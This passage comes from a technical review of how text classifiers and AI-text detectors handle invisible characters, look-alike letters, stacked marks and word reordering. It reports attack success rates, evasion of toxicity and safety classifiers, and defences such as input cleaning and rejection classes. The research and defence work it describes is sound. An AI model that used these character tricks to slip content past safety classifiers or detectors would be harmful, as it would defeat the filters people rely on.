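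A genetic search chose where to put up to five of these changes in each text. It started from 32 random candidates and improved them over at most ten rounds, using only the classifier's output. The results therefore measure worst-case robustness, though a longer search might have found more harmful changes.

The last column of the table shows how often the search, using five changes of the most effective kind, made the classifier output a class the researchers had picked in advance.

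| Model | Task | Effect of invisible characters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | labelling names in a text | none | 90.2% |
| DistilBERT, uncased | recognising six emotions | none | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa | entailment (MNLI) | lower accuracy | 80.0% |

The success rates for MNLI and named-entity recognition aren't comparable. On MNLI, the search targeted each of the three classes in turn, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any change to the text. In named-entity recognition, an attempt succeeded if at least one token received the target label.

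The column on invisible characters is consistent with the tokenisers' code. BERT's tokeniser, which DistilBERT shares, deletes all three characters before it splits the text, so the search could not use them to change the model's input. Boucher and colleagues suggested that either the models had seen such characters in training or their tokenisers ignored them. The code shows that the second explanation is correct. Invisible characters also had no effect on IBM's classifier for toxic comments, while the other three kinds of change lowered its performance by up to 75%.

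RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps invisible characters. In one example, the model gave a 99.8% probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud." contradict each other. Adding five zero-width spaces to the first sentence lowered the probability to 0.3%. One of the spaces was inside "fool", so the network received "fo" and "ol" with extra tokens in between.

With invisible characters inserted, RoBERTa received fragments of a familiar word, much as it would after a typo. Boucher and colleagues describe invisible characters as turning into unknown tokens, but that can't have happened here because RoBERTa's tokeniser never produces unknown tokens.

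### Why a tokeniser that cleans its input can still fail

Direction controls and letters hidden with backspaces misled BERT and DistilBERT. Their tokeniser deletes the direction controls and backspaces, but it does not reorder the text or erase the hidden letters.

If a stored text contains "thrix", a backspace and "lling", the screen shows "thrilling" because the backspace hides the x. BERT's tokeniser removes the backspace but keeps the x, so the network receives the pieces of "thrixlling". Direction-control characters can similarly make a stored "thirlling" appear as "thrilling". The tokeniser deletes these characters but leaves the letters in the wrong order.

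In both cases BERT receives an ordinary typo that the reader can't see. The damage should therefore be similar to that of a deliberately chosen typo. Sun and colleagues found that one such typo lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by about 24 points.

A program can prevent these failures by applying direction controls and deletions before it removes the control characters, so that the stored text matches the screen, as Boucher and colleagues recommend. They also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. With a translation model, this countered every change except some of the look-alikes, but it lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2% because the software sometimes misread it.

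Hidden letters are also less likely than invisible characters to reach a classifier by accident. Most programs don't copy deleted letters to the clipboard, so someone usually has to send the raw text directly to the model.

### Look-alike letters

None of the tokenisers converts a Cyrillic а to a Latin a, and look-alikes lowered accuracy in every classifier that Boucher and colleagues tested. Their explanation is that the network receives a vector that pretraining rarely used if the vocabulary contains the unusual letter, and an unknown token if it doesn't.

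The first explanation is more accurate for common look-alikes, because Mady and colleagues found no unknown tokens in texts altered this way. The altered texts had 3.40 times as many tokens as the originals with BERT's tokeniser, 4.00 times with RoBERTa's and 4.12 times with DeBERTaV3's, so some tokens were probably single letters.

When the token count grows 4.12 times, a model that reads at most 512 tokens can take in only the text that would normally fill 124. A short film review would still fit, but for long documents some of the damage may come from missing text and not from misleading pieces.

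Random changes alone can also cause large losses. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, replaced random letters with characters of similar shape and tested RoBERTa on the altered text. To find these characters, they trained a network on small images of about 65,000 Unicode characters and picked each replacement from the 20 nearest neighbours of the original letter. At the mildest setting, they altered about a fifth of the words and replaced each letter in those words with a probability of one in five, so roughly 4% of all letters changed.

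On SNLI, an entailment data set similar to MNLI, RoBERTa lost more than 40% of its clean accuracy of 90.4%, leaving at most 54%. At the strongest setting it did worse than guessing. Real misspellings from Wikipedia removed 15–20% of the clean accuracy at the mildest setting, and phonetic spellings removed at most 10% even at the strongest.

RoBERTa's tokeniser probably explains the difference. A mistyped letter is still a common Latin letter, so the tokeniser can often join it to its neighbours. A character from another script takes two or three bytes, which rarely combine with the English letters around them, so the word is split into more and smaller pieces. But some similar-looking characters may have been hard for people to read too, which would account for part of the loss.

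The choice of test texts can exaggerate such losses. For *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a data set of 38,000 altered comments with nine kinds of change, including look-alike characters and repeated letters. They altered the words that contributed most to a comment's toxicity, tried again if the comment didn't mislead a detector, and kept only the comments that did. A classifier that resembles this detector will do badly on these comments, but we can't infer much from that about its accuracy on altered comments in general.

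### Four combinations of cleaned and raw text

Fragmentation may do less harm to a classifier that has seen fragmented text in training. Mady and colleagues tested this by training two DeBERTaV3 detectors of AI-written text, one on raw text and the other on cleaned text. A separate program cleaned the text by converting look-alikes, removing accents and invisible characters, and merging repeated spaces. The researchers tested both detectors on raw and cleaned versions of RAID, a benchmark of human and AI-written texts with eleven kinds of alteration.

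The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Training text | Test text | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces | Extra spaces | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaned | raw | 95.3 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| raw | raw | 97.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| cleaned | cleaned | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
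| raw | cleaned | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 |

The first two rows use the same tokeniser and network design, so the text with zero-width spaces produced the same tokens in both. The detector trained on cleaned text caught 1.1% of these texts, while the one trained on raw text caught 73.8%. Most of the failure in the first row therefore came from the difference between training and test text rather than from fragmentation alone.

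However, the detection rate in the second row was still 23 points lower for texts with zero-width spaces than for texts without them, even though the detector had seen many such texts in training. Fragments and missing text may account for the remaining loss. The experiment therefore supports both explanations of brittleness, with distribution shift accounting for the larger part. The proportions may differ for other tasks, because a detector of AI-written text relies more on style than on the meaning of particular words.

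Zero-width spaces probably did more damage than look-alikes because DeBERTaV3's tokeniser turns them into ordinary spaces. RAID puts zero-width spaces between nearly all the letters, so "thrilling" becomes nine one-letter words. Extra spaces between words had no effect, as expected, since the tokeniser merges them.

Cleaning the test text worked equally well for look-alikes and zero-width spaces, whichever text the detector had trained on. In the last two rows, the figures for both are identical to those for unaltered text, because the program had restored the original texts.

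Cleaning the training text unintentionally shrank the training set. RAID contains several altered copies of each text, and cleaning made the copies with look-alikes, invisible characters or extra spaces identical to the original. The researchers' software then deleted them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore never trained on the altered texts that could have prepared it for the raw test.

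Losing these examples matters mainly when nobody cleans the test text. With cleaning, the two detectors caught 95.4% and 97.0% of the altered texts. This difference is too small to mean much, because the detection rate varied by more than ten points when Mady and colleagues trained an earlier version of the detector three times with different random seeds. The gaps of more than 70 points between the first two rows are far too large to be due to chance.

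Mady and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa detectors on raw text, but tested them only on cleaned text. Their results therefore don't show whether look-alikes do the most harm to DeBERTaV3, whose tokeniser produced the most extra tokens.

### The amount of change

RAID contains far fewer misspellings than look-alikes, which may be why DeBERTaV3 seems to tolerate misspellings much better in the table. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured how similar the altered RAID texts are to the originals by comparing their three-character sequences. A similarity of 1 means that the sequences are the same.

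| Change | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces | 0.000 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 |
| Extra spaces | 0.930 |
| Misspellings | 0.991 |

The invisible characters changed every sequence, while the misspellings changed very few, so DeBERTaV3's stable score on misspelled text is not evidence that it can handle typos. By contrast, Boucher and colleagues made at most five changes per text but chose them for their effect.

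Extra spaces are a better test of the tokeniser because they change little of the text. They made no difference to a DeBERTaV3 detector, but a RoBERTa detector tested by Shill and Nandi caught 23% of unaltered AI-written texts and none with extra spaces. RoBERTa's tokeniser makes each extra space a separate token, so the spaces reach its network but not DeBERTaV3's. The detectors also had different training data, so the tokeniser may not be the only cause. But merging the spaces before tokenisation restored detection to at least 90% of its normal level.

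### Errors on both classes

Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the AI-written texts, because they simulate someone trying to avoid detection. But human-written text can also contain unusual characters, for instance from formatting, so Shill and Nandi made the same changes to both kinds of text. They tested nine detectors. Two were trained classifiers, and the other seven used a text generator to measure how predictable a text is, on the assumption that AI-written text is more predictable.

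Let S be a detector's score, with a higher score meaning "more likely AI". M stands for a random AI-written text and H for a random human-written one, and Mₐ and Hₐ are their altered versions. The usual test measures

P(S(Mₐ) > S(H))

which is the probability that an altered AI-written text scores higher than an unaltered human one. The two-sided test measures

P(S(Mₐ) > S(Hₐ))

In both, 0.5 means that the detector can't tell the classes apart.

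On unaltered text, the RoBERTa detector scored 0.72 and RADAR, the other trained classifier, scored 0.87. With zero-width spaces, RoBERTa scored 0.02 on the usual test and 0.47 on the two-sided one, while RADAR scored 0.96 and 0.57. The two-sided scores show that both detectors had lost nearly all ability to recognise AI-written text, although RADAR appeared to improve on the usual test. The invisible characters pushed the scores of human-written and AI-written text in the same direction, towards "human" for RoBERTa and towards "AI" for RADAR.

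The next table shows the percentage of texts that four of the detectors flagged as AI-written, at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector | Type | AI texts, unaltered | AI texts, zero-width spaces | Human texts, zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | predictability | 21 | 95 | 98 |
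| Binoculars | predictability | 74 | 80 | 62 |

The two trained classifiers missed every altered AI-written text but flagged no human-written text as AI-written. Look-alike letters had the same effect on them. RADAR's scores rose above those of most unaltered human texts but did not exceed the threshold.

The false accusations came from detectors that measure predictability. A text with an invisible character after almost every letter may be easy for a text generator to predict, because the generator can learn from the first few words what comes next. This mechanism doesn't apply to encoder classifiers, but they can still make errors in either direction, because fine-tuning doesn't determine which class they assign to a text full of unfamiliar fragments. Kang and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by altering the harmless comments in their data set as well as the toxic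 ones, so that a classifier couldn't treat strange characters as a sign of toxicity.

Shill and Nandi restored all nine detectors by removing the invisible characters, converting look-alikes with a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC normalization. This cleaning exactly recovered 97% of the texts with zero-width spaces, and detection returned to normal without changing the thresholds. For look-alikes, the detection rate was between 86% and 104% of normal. The share of human texts that the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged fell from 98% to 1%.

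A longer table of look-alikes did not work better. Unicode's list of 1,861 characters that resemble ordinary letters, digits or symbols converted more of the altered letters, but it also changed 15% of the unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the short table. Four of the nine detectors then flagged more human authors. This is partly because several letters can share one shape, so the list may turn a look-alike of a capital I into a small l, which creates a new spelling error.

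### Removing accents from a language that uses them

Many Polish speakers leave out accents when they type quickly. Readers can usually tell which word they mean, although some words differ only in an accent, such as "sąd" (court) and "sad" (orchard).

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier that they built by fine-tuning HerBERT, a cased Polish model of about BERT's size. The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful prompts in several ways and counted how many of these decisions changed. The table also gives macro F1, the average of the five categories' F1 scores, which was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

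| Change | Included in training | Decisions changed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accents removed | yes | 2.6% | 0.486 |
| Look-alike letters | yes | 5.5% | 0.477 |
| Digits in place of letters | yes | 7.1% | 0.415 |
| Spaces inside words | no | 10.0% | 0.409 |
| Repeated letters | no | 14.6% | 0.296 |

Removing the accents did the least damage, changing 2.6% of the decisions. With five decisions for each of the 520 prompts, that is about 68 changed decisions. They could be concentrated in as few as 14 prompts or spread across 68, which would be 13% of the prompts.

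The classifier's training data also included this change. The researchers' software had removed accents from some texts and added look-alikes, digits and typos to others. Górski and colleagues therefore call the test a partly closed loop. The three changes included in training did less damage than the two that were not. This fits Mady and colleagues' finding that a network can adapt to fragmented words, but the changes also differ in severity. Górski and colleagues did not test a classifier trained without altered texts, so the 2.6% is probably lower than it would be for a Polish classifier with ordinary fine-tuning.

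Their clean-up program reversed all the look-alikes, which reduced the share of changed decisions from 5.5% to zero. It did not try to restore the accents, because a program would have to use the sentence to determine whether "sad" means a court or an orchard.

An uncased BERT tokeniser removes the accents from every text, so leaving them out can't change the prediction. In a language where accents distinguish words, this also causes some under-sensitivity. For example, the classifier can't tell the Polish word "sąd" from "sad", even when the writer includes the accent. The tokeniser does keep the stroke on the Polish letter ł, so leaving that out can still change the prediction.

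Tables that replace look-alike letters cause a similar problem in other scripts. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones repairs an altered English text but damages a Russian one. Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether their method would work for other scripts.

### Adding accents to English

In English, an added accent rarely changes the meaning, so a classifier should ignore it. Uncased BERT and DistilBERT do, because their tokenisers remove accents, so no combination of ordinary accents added to a text can change their predictions.

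The other models usually split the accented word into different pieces, as they would with a typo. The closest measurement is Eger and Benz's experiment with similar-looking characters, which included some accented letters, such as "āre" for "are", but didn't report a separate figure for them. Accented letters may do less harm than characters from other scripts because the tokeniser and the network were trained on English text that includes some of them, in names and borrowed words such as "café".

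### Stacked combining marks

Unicode allows any number of combining marks on one letter, and some people stack them to make text look distorted. Uncased BERT removes ordinary combining accents, however many there are.

In cased BERT, a single mark that is missing from the vocabulary turns the entire word into an unknown token. Suppose that each kind of mark has a 20% chance of being missing, independently of the others. A word with five different marks would then be lost with a probability of

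1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Large stacks of marks can also exceed the 100-character limit per word in Hugging Face's version. A nine-letter word with eleven marks on each letter has 108 characters, so it becomes an unknown token even if the vocabulary contains every mark.

With RoBERTa's tokeniser, each mark on a letter can add up to two tokens, so ten marks on each letter of a nine-letter word can add 180. Three such words could fill the model's entire input. DeBERTaV3's clean-up merges a mark into its letter only if Unicode has a single character for the combination, so when a letter has many marks, most of them remain.

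## Reordering tests: when the prediction stays the same and when it should not

Reordering a sentence keeps nearly all its tokens, so these tests mainly measure how the network uses token position. Researchers reorder text in three ways, and a good classifier should respond differently to each.

| Test | Before | After | What a good classifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling into nonsense | How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer? | marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung? | reject the text, or give all classes similar probabilities |
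| Swap that changes the meaning | flights from New York to Florida | flights from Florida to New York | change the class if it depends on the difference |
| Reordering that keeps the meaning | The team also toured in Australia in 1953. | In 1953, the team also toured in Australia. | keep the class |

Whether a swap should change the prediction depends on the task. Both flight phrases are about travel, so a topic classifier should give them the same label, but a duplicate-question classifier should treat them as different.

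### Scrambling correctly labelled sentences

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of shuffling words on six two-class tasks, including MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and QNLI (whether a passage answers a question). They used only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers from both classes, so accuracy before shuffling was 100% and random guessing would give 50%.

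They then shuffled one sentence in each example and left the final punctuation mark in place. They moved single words in one version and blocks of two or three words in others. With three-word blocks, the question about smoking became "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?" They averaged the results over ten random shuffles and the three models.

If p is the accuracy after shuffling, in per cent, their word-order sensitivity score is

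s = (100 − p) / 50

The score s is 0 for a classifier that never changes its predictions and 1 for one whose accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy fell to 50.69% on CoLA, the test of grammatical acceptability, so s = 49.31 / 50 = 0.99. It fell to 75.69% on the entailment task RTE, so s = 24.31 / 50 = 0.49.

| Task | Single words shuffled | Two-word blocks | Three-word blocks | Sensitivity, single words |
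|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 0.99 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 0.49 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 0.21 |

A classifier can have a sensitivity near 1 without guessing. On CoLA, average confidence rose slightly after shuffling, from 0.93 to 0.95. Accuracy was near 50% because the classifier usually labeled shuffled sentences "unacceptable", which was the original label of half of the examples.

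Four of the other tasks also have a class that can serve as a rejection, such as "not entailment" or "not duplicate". A classifier that rejected all scrambled text would keep every negative label and lose every positive one, so 50% of its labels would stay the same. If p% of all labels stay the same, at least (2p − 100)% of the positive ones must, even if every negative one does. Although one of the two texts contained a jumbled sentence, at least 51% of positive examples kept their label on RTE, 66% on QQP, 68% on MRPC and 79% on QNLI. The RTE figure is the least certain because only 144 of its examples passed the filters for the RoBERTa classifier, compared with 25,366 for QQP.

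Accuracy rises with block length in every row. Two-word blocks keep about half of all neighbouring pairs together, and three-word blocks about two thirds, so phrases such as "not good" often survive. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouatre and colleagues, 2022) studied finer scrambling, of subwords and characters. According to *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024), models in that study still performed well if the local order stayed intact, and made limited use of the global order. This held for different pretraining methods and tokenisers.

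### Confidence on nonsense

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) used a stricter shuffle that separated every pair of neighbouring words. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept its prediction for 79% of MNLI examples, 88% of QQP examples and 85% of SST-2 examples. Random agreement on MNLI would be 33%. Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals.

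Gupta and colleagues destroyed texts in nine ways, including shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, and deleting or replacing the half of the tokens that mattered least to the classifier. Averaged over all nine, RoBERTa's confidence was 94.6% on MNLI and 99.1% on SST-2, compared with 98.3% and 99.8% on intact text. Confidence is therefore almost no help in detecting nonsense input. When they set a confidence threshold for rejecting texts, it caught only 36% of the destroyed SST-2 sentences.

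They also tried three standard calibration methods, which bring a classifier's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. On MNLI, the share of predictions that stayed the same after reordering remained between 80% and 82%. This test could not have shown a benefit from one of the methods, temperature scaling, because temperature scaling divides the scores of all classes by the same number, which changes the confidence but never the predicted class.

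People did much worse than RoBERTa on the destroyed examples. Crowd workers tried to reconstruct 450 of them and label the entailment. They were right 35% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 77% on intact examples. RoBERTa kept 72% of its predictions under the same nine changes. The 35% is accuracy and the 72% is agreement with an earlier prediction, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

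The cause seems to lie in the labelled examples rather than in masked-word pretraining. On MNLI, with all nine changes combined, BERT kept 67% of its predictions. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot replaced tokens, kept 69%. ESIM, an older network that reads words in sequence and starts from fixed word vectors, kept 74%. These networks behave alike despite very different designs and pretraining, and what they have in common is the labelled examples.

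### Fine-tuning on shuffled words

Pham and colleagues tested classifiers fine-tuned only on ordered text, so some of the lost accuracy could come from scrambled sentences being unfamiliar rather than from missing information. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, removed this mismatch between fine-tuning and test text by shuffling the words in both. Their results show how well a classifier can do without word order.

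The table gives accuracy in per cent on the GLUE test sets, except for CoLA, which is scored by a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions.

| Task | BERT, ordered | BERT, shuffled | RoBERTa, ordered | RoBERTa, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
| MNLI | 84.2 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 85.5 |
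| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| CoLA | 50.7 | 14.3 | 58.8 | 10.4 |

Without word order, BERT loses 1.6 points on QQP and RoBERTa loses 1.3. On such data, a model can reduce its training loss during fine-tuning almost as far by learning which words matter as by learning how they fit together. Order matters more for sentiment, where RoBERTa lost ten points without it.

Large losses on particular constructions also don't show up in the average. GLUE includes a diagnostic set of sentences sorted by linguistic phenomenon. On double negatives, such as "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", BERT's correlation with the correct labels fell from 31.7 to −4.3 without word order. On sentences that depend on words like "all" and "some", it fell from 61.8 to 46.1. Ordinary test sets contain too few of these sentences to affect the overall score much.

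Shuffling the words of a long document can even improve accuracy. In Hessel and Schofield's test, BERT sorted medical transcripts into 40 categories with 30.1% accuracy on ordered text and 34.3% on shuffled text. The transcripts average 578 tokens, which is longer than BERT's input limit. Shuffling a transcript before truncating it gives BERT a sample of words from the whole document, which may explain the gain.

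Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on shuffled sentences and tested it on normal ones. It reached 92.0% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 94.0% after normal fine-tuning, and 97% of its usual accuracy on MNLI. In all these experiments the encoder had been pretrained on ordered text, so the results don't show the effect of pretraining on shuffled text.

Hessel and Schofield also compared each word's vector in a sentence with the vectors from shuffled versions, using encoders they had not fine-tuned. They could match the words far better than chance at every layer. Later layers were more sensitive to order, but the shuffled versions' vectors and attention patterns still clearly resembled those of the original sentence. A word's final vector therefore keeps much information that doesn't depend on its position, and an output layer can use that information alone.

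### The words that decide the label

Pham and colleagues used LIME to find out what the classifiers use instead of word order. LIME repeatedly hides random words in a text and uses the changes in the classifier's confidence to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. They took the 523 SST-2 sentences for which RoBERTa had labelled all five shuffled versions correctly, and looked up the most important word of each sentence in a dictionary of positive and negative words.

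The dictionary contained 300 of these words. The sentence was positive in all 174 cases where the word was positive, and negative in 119 of the 126 cases where the word was negative. "Thrilling" is the deciding word in the review from the first section, and it stays in the sentence when the words are reordered.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 examples, assuming that words missing from the dictionary are as reliable as those in it. They could directly confirm 293 correct labels, or 36% of the 804 examples they started with. A larger dictionary raises this share to about 46%, but positive words were then right only 86% of the time. The estimate also relies on the classifier to pick out the important word, so a simple word list might not do as well. Still, one word is clearly enough to predict the label for a large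 part of this data set.

On four of the six tasks, a word also contributed about as much to the label in a shuffled sentence as in the original. The exceptions were CoLA and RTE, the two tasks with the highest sensitivity scores.

In tasks with two texts, the classifiers rely on words that the texts share. In one QNLI example, the question was how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the passage included "Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964". RoBERTa also classified the passage as answering "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", with a confidence of 0.99.

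Pham and colleagues traced this behaviour to 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads. In these heads, the strongest links between question and passage joined matching words, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they appeared. Switching off the 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on QNLI examples that the model had classified correctly, about halfway to the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores because it shows that the predictions depend on the matching.

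### Orders that change a prediction

Scrambling the word order sometimes changes the predicted class. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that entailment models mostly give scrambled examples the same labels as the originals. But for some examples that a model had labelled incorrectly, a scrambled order produced the correct label.

Such a scramble contains no more information than the original sentence and is harder to read, so the improvement can't come from better understanding. Word order affects these predictions partly for reasons unrelated to meaning. Random tests also cover few of the possible orders. A sentence of eight different words has 8! − 1 = 40,319 other orders, and Pham and colleagues tried ten shuffles per example. Some untested order may therefore flip the label even when average agreement is high, just as some typo may do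 so even when a model handles random typos well.

### Teaching a classifier to reject scrambled text

An encoder classifier can easily learn to recognise nonsense if its training data includes some. Gupta and colleagues added a class called "invalid" and trained RoBERTa on destroyed texts as well as intact ones. It then recognised 97% of the destroyed examples in MNLI and 96% in SST-2. Accuracy on intact text fell by one to two points, to 85.4% on MNLI and 92.8% on SST-2.

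*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes the same approach for a BERT entailment classifier. The classifier was trained on MNLI but was also highly sensitive to scrambling in ANLI, a harder entailment data set it was not trained on.

Pham and colleagues kept the original classes but, before the usual fine-tuning, trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On RTE, its sensitivity score rose from 0.38 to 0.72, and its average accuracy on intact text rose from 72.2% to 73.2%. On SST-2, sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 0.46, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.2%. Greater sensitivity to word order brought little benefit on normal test sets, as one would expect if few of their labels depend on word order.

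A classifier that rejects every nonsensical reordering can still confuse valid sentences that contain the same words but mean different things, such as "Flights from Florida to New York" and "Flights from New York to Florida."

### Swaps that change the meaning

Ordinary data sets contain few pairs of this kind. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, note that QQP has only about 1,000 question pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are duplicates. A classifier that assumes questions with the same words are duplicates is therefore right on most of these pairs.

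Zhang and colleagues built a data set in which this rule fails. Their program tagged the words of a real sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and refilled each position with a word of the same type from the same sentence. It then used a language model to choose the most natural result and discarded sentences much less probable than the original. This produced pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

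Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so Zhang and colleagues needed another source of paraphrases. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often moves a phrase or replaces a word without changing the meaning. People corrected or rejected awkward swapped sentences, and five people judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

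They fine-tuned BERT on QQP and tested it on 677 pairs made from Quora questions, then repeated the test after adding about 12,000 such pairs to the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT and three older networks. The bag-of-words model uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each sentence. DecAtt matches words between the sentences but ignores word order. DIIN, which has 590,000 parameters, compares longer sequences of words.

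| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

BERT's 33.5% accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS is far below the 50% expected from random guessing because BERT labeled almost every pair a duplicate. Only 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that labeled every pair a duplicate would score about 31%.

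Learning to use word order accounts for only part of BERT's large gain to 85.0%. The added pairs also teach that sentences with the same words usually differ in meaning. A classifier that reversed its old rule and called every such pair different would score about 69%. DecAtt, which cannot use word order, ended close to that. BERT's other 16 points must come from distinguishing the pairs that share a meaning from those that don't.

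The Wikipedia part of PAWS is a better test because it is more balanced, with 44% paraphrases. Always answering "different" would give 56% accuracy, and the bag-of-words model (55.8%) and DecAtt (57.1%) scored about the same. BERT reached 90.4% after training on such pairs, so it can learn to use word order well when the labels require it.

Training on the Quora pairs did not reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions, which was still 90.5%. It also helped somewhat on other text. Zhang and colleagues measured how well DIIN ranks paraphrases above other pairs. On Wikipedia sentences, its score rose from 46.0 to 70.5 after training on the Quora pairs, but it reached 92.9 after training on Wikipedia pairs. DIIN's accuracy on the Quora pairs also nearly equalled BERT's, although DIIN has no pretrained encoder. Success on PAWS therefore depends more on the training pairs than on the encoder.

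In a simpler version of the test, Pham and colleagues swapped two random nouns. The classifiers kept 87% of their correct predictions on QQP and 98% on SST-2. Only the QQP figure is concerning, because swapping nouns such as "film" and "performances" in an SST-2 review rarely turns a good review into a bad one. Nobody relabelled the swapped sentences, so it isn't clear how many predictions should have changed.

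### Role swaps, passives and typos compared

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, compared reordering with typos in the same classifiers and did relabel the altered texts. They tested BERT on four classification tasks:

- coreference: which of two people does a pronoun refer to?
- sentiment, with sentences from SST-2
- dialogue: does the last remark contradict what came before?
- names: which words name a person, place, organisation or other entity?

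The researchers prompted GPT-4o to make one small change to each test example. Paid crowd workers checked that each change was correct and fluent, and then other people labeled the new text without seeing the old label. This left about 100 examples per task for each of 17 kinds of change.

Three of the changes matter most here. A role swap exchanges two participants around the same verb, so "Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob". An active-to-passive change keeps the meaning but adds words, so "Billy beat Tommy" becomes "Tommy was beaten by Billy". A spelling change adds or drops one letter, or swaps two neighbouring ones.

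Let oᵢ be 1 if the classifier labels original example i correctly and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the altered example, judged against its new label. The score, which Otmakhova and colleagues call unrobustness, is

U = (100 / N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

U counts every example on which the classifier switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If ten of 100 predictions become wrong and ten others become right, accuracy stays the same but U is 20. Improvements are included because they also show that the classifier depends on wording. For the names task, oᵢ and mᵢ are F1 scores between 0 and 1.

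The table gives the scores of a fine-tuned cased BERT.

| Change | Coreference | Sentiment | Dialogue | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | 30.6 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Active to passive | 35.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Spelling | 11.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

On coreference, both kinds of reordering, role swaps and passives, did about three times as much damage as typos. The scores are imprecise because there are so few examples, but the difference is too large to be chance. The confidence intervals are 21–42 for role swaps, 27–46 for passives and 6–19 for typos. On sentiment, the intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking is unreliable.

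The two high scores on coreference reflect different errors. A role swap changed the correct answer in 82% of the examples, so a classifier that always kept its old answer would have scored about 82. BERT scored 30.6, so it adjusted correctly to most of the swaps. Changing a sentence to the passive should not have changed the answer, but BERT was over-sensitive to this reordering and switched between right and wrong in more than a third of the examples. BERT may have learned to favour a name in a certain position, which works for role swaps but fails when the passive moves the names without changing who did what.

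GPT-5, a far larger model that Otmakhova and colleagues did not fine-tune, scored 16.7 for role swaps and 9.5 for passives on the same task. It did much better on passives, but it still made errors on role swaps.

On sentiment, adding a negation did much more damage than any reordering, with a score of 22.9 for BERT. The negation reversed the correct label in about half of the examples. The damage fits the evidence on single words, because "not thrilling" still contains "thrilling".

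Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes to grammar or style expose more brittleness than typos do. For BERT, the difference is clearest on coreference. They did not choose the typos to mislead the classifier, so the comparison holds only for average-case robustness.

### When word order is redundant

Chen and colleagues defend classifiers that ignore word order, arguing that a reader can often tell who did what from the words alone. For example, a reader can recover "The cat is chasing two balls" from the scramble "Is chasing two balls the cat", because "is" needs a singular subject and balls do not chase things. The order of such a sentence is redundant, so a classifier that keeps its label after the scramble may have lost no information. Scrambling "The cat chased the mouse" does lose information, because "The mouse chased the cat" also makes sense.

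They measured redundancy with mutual information, the amount that one variable tells us about another. If S is a sentence and T a random scramble of it, then

I(S; T) = E[log₂ p(s | t) / p(s)]

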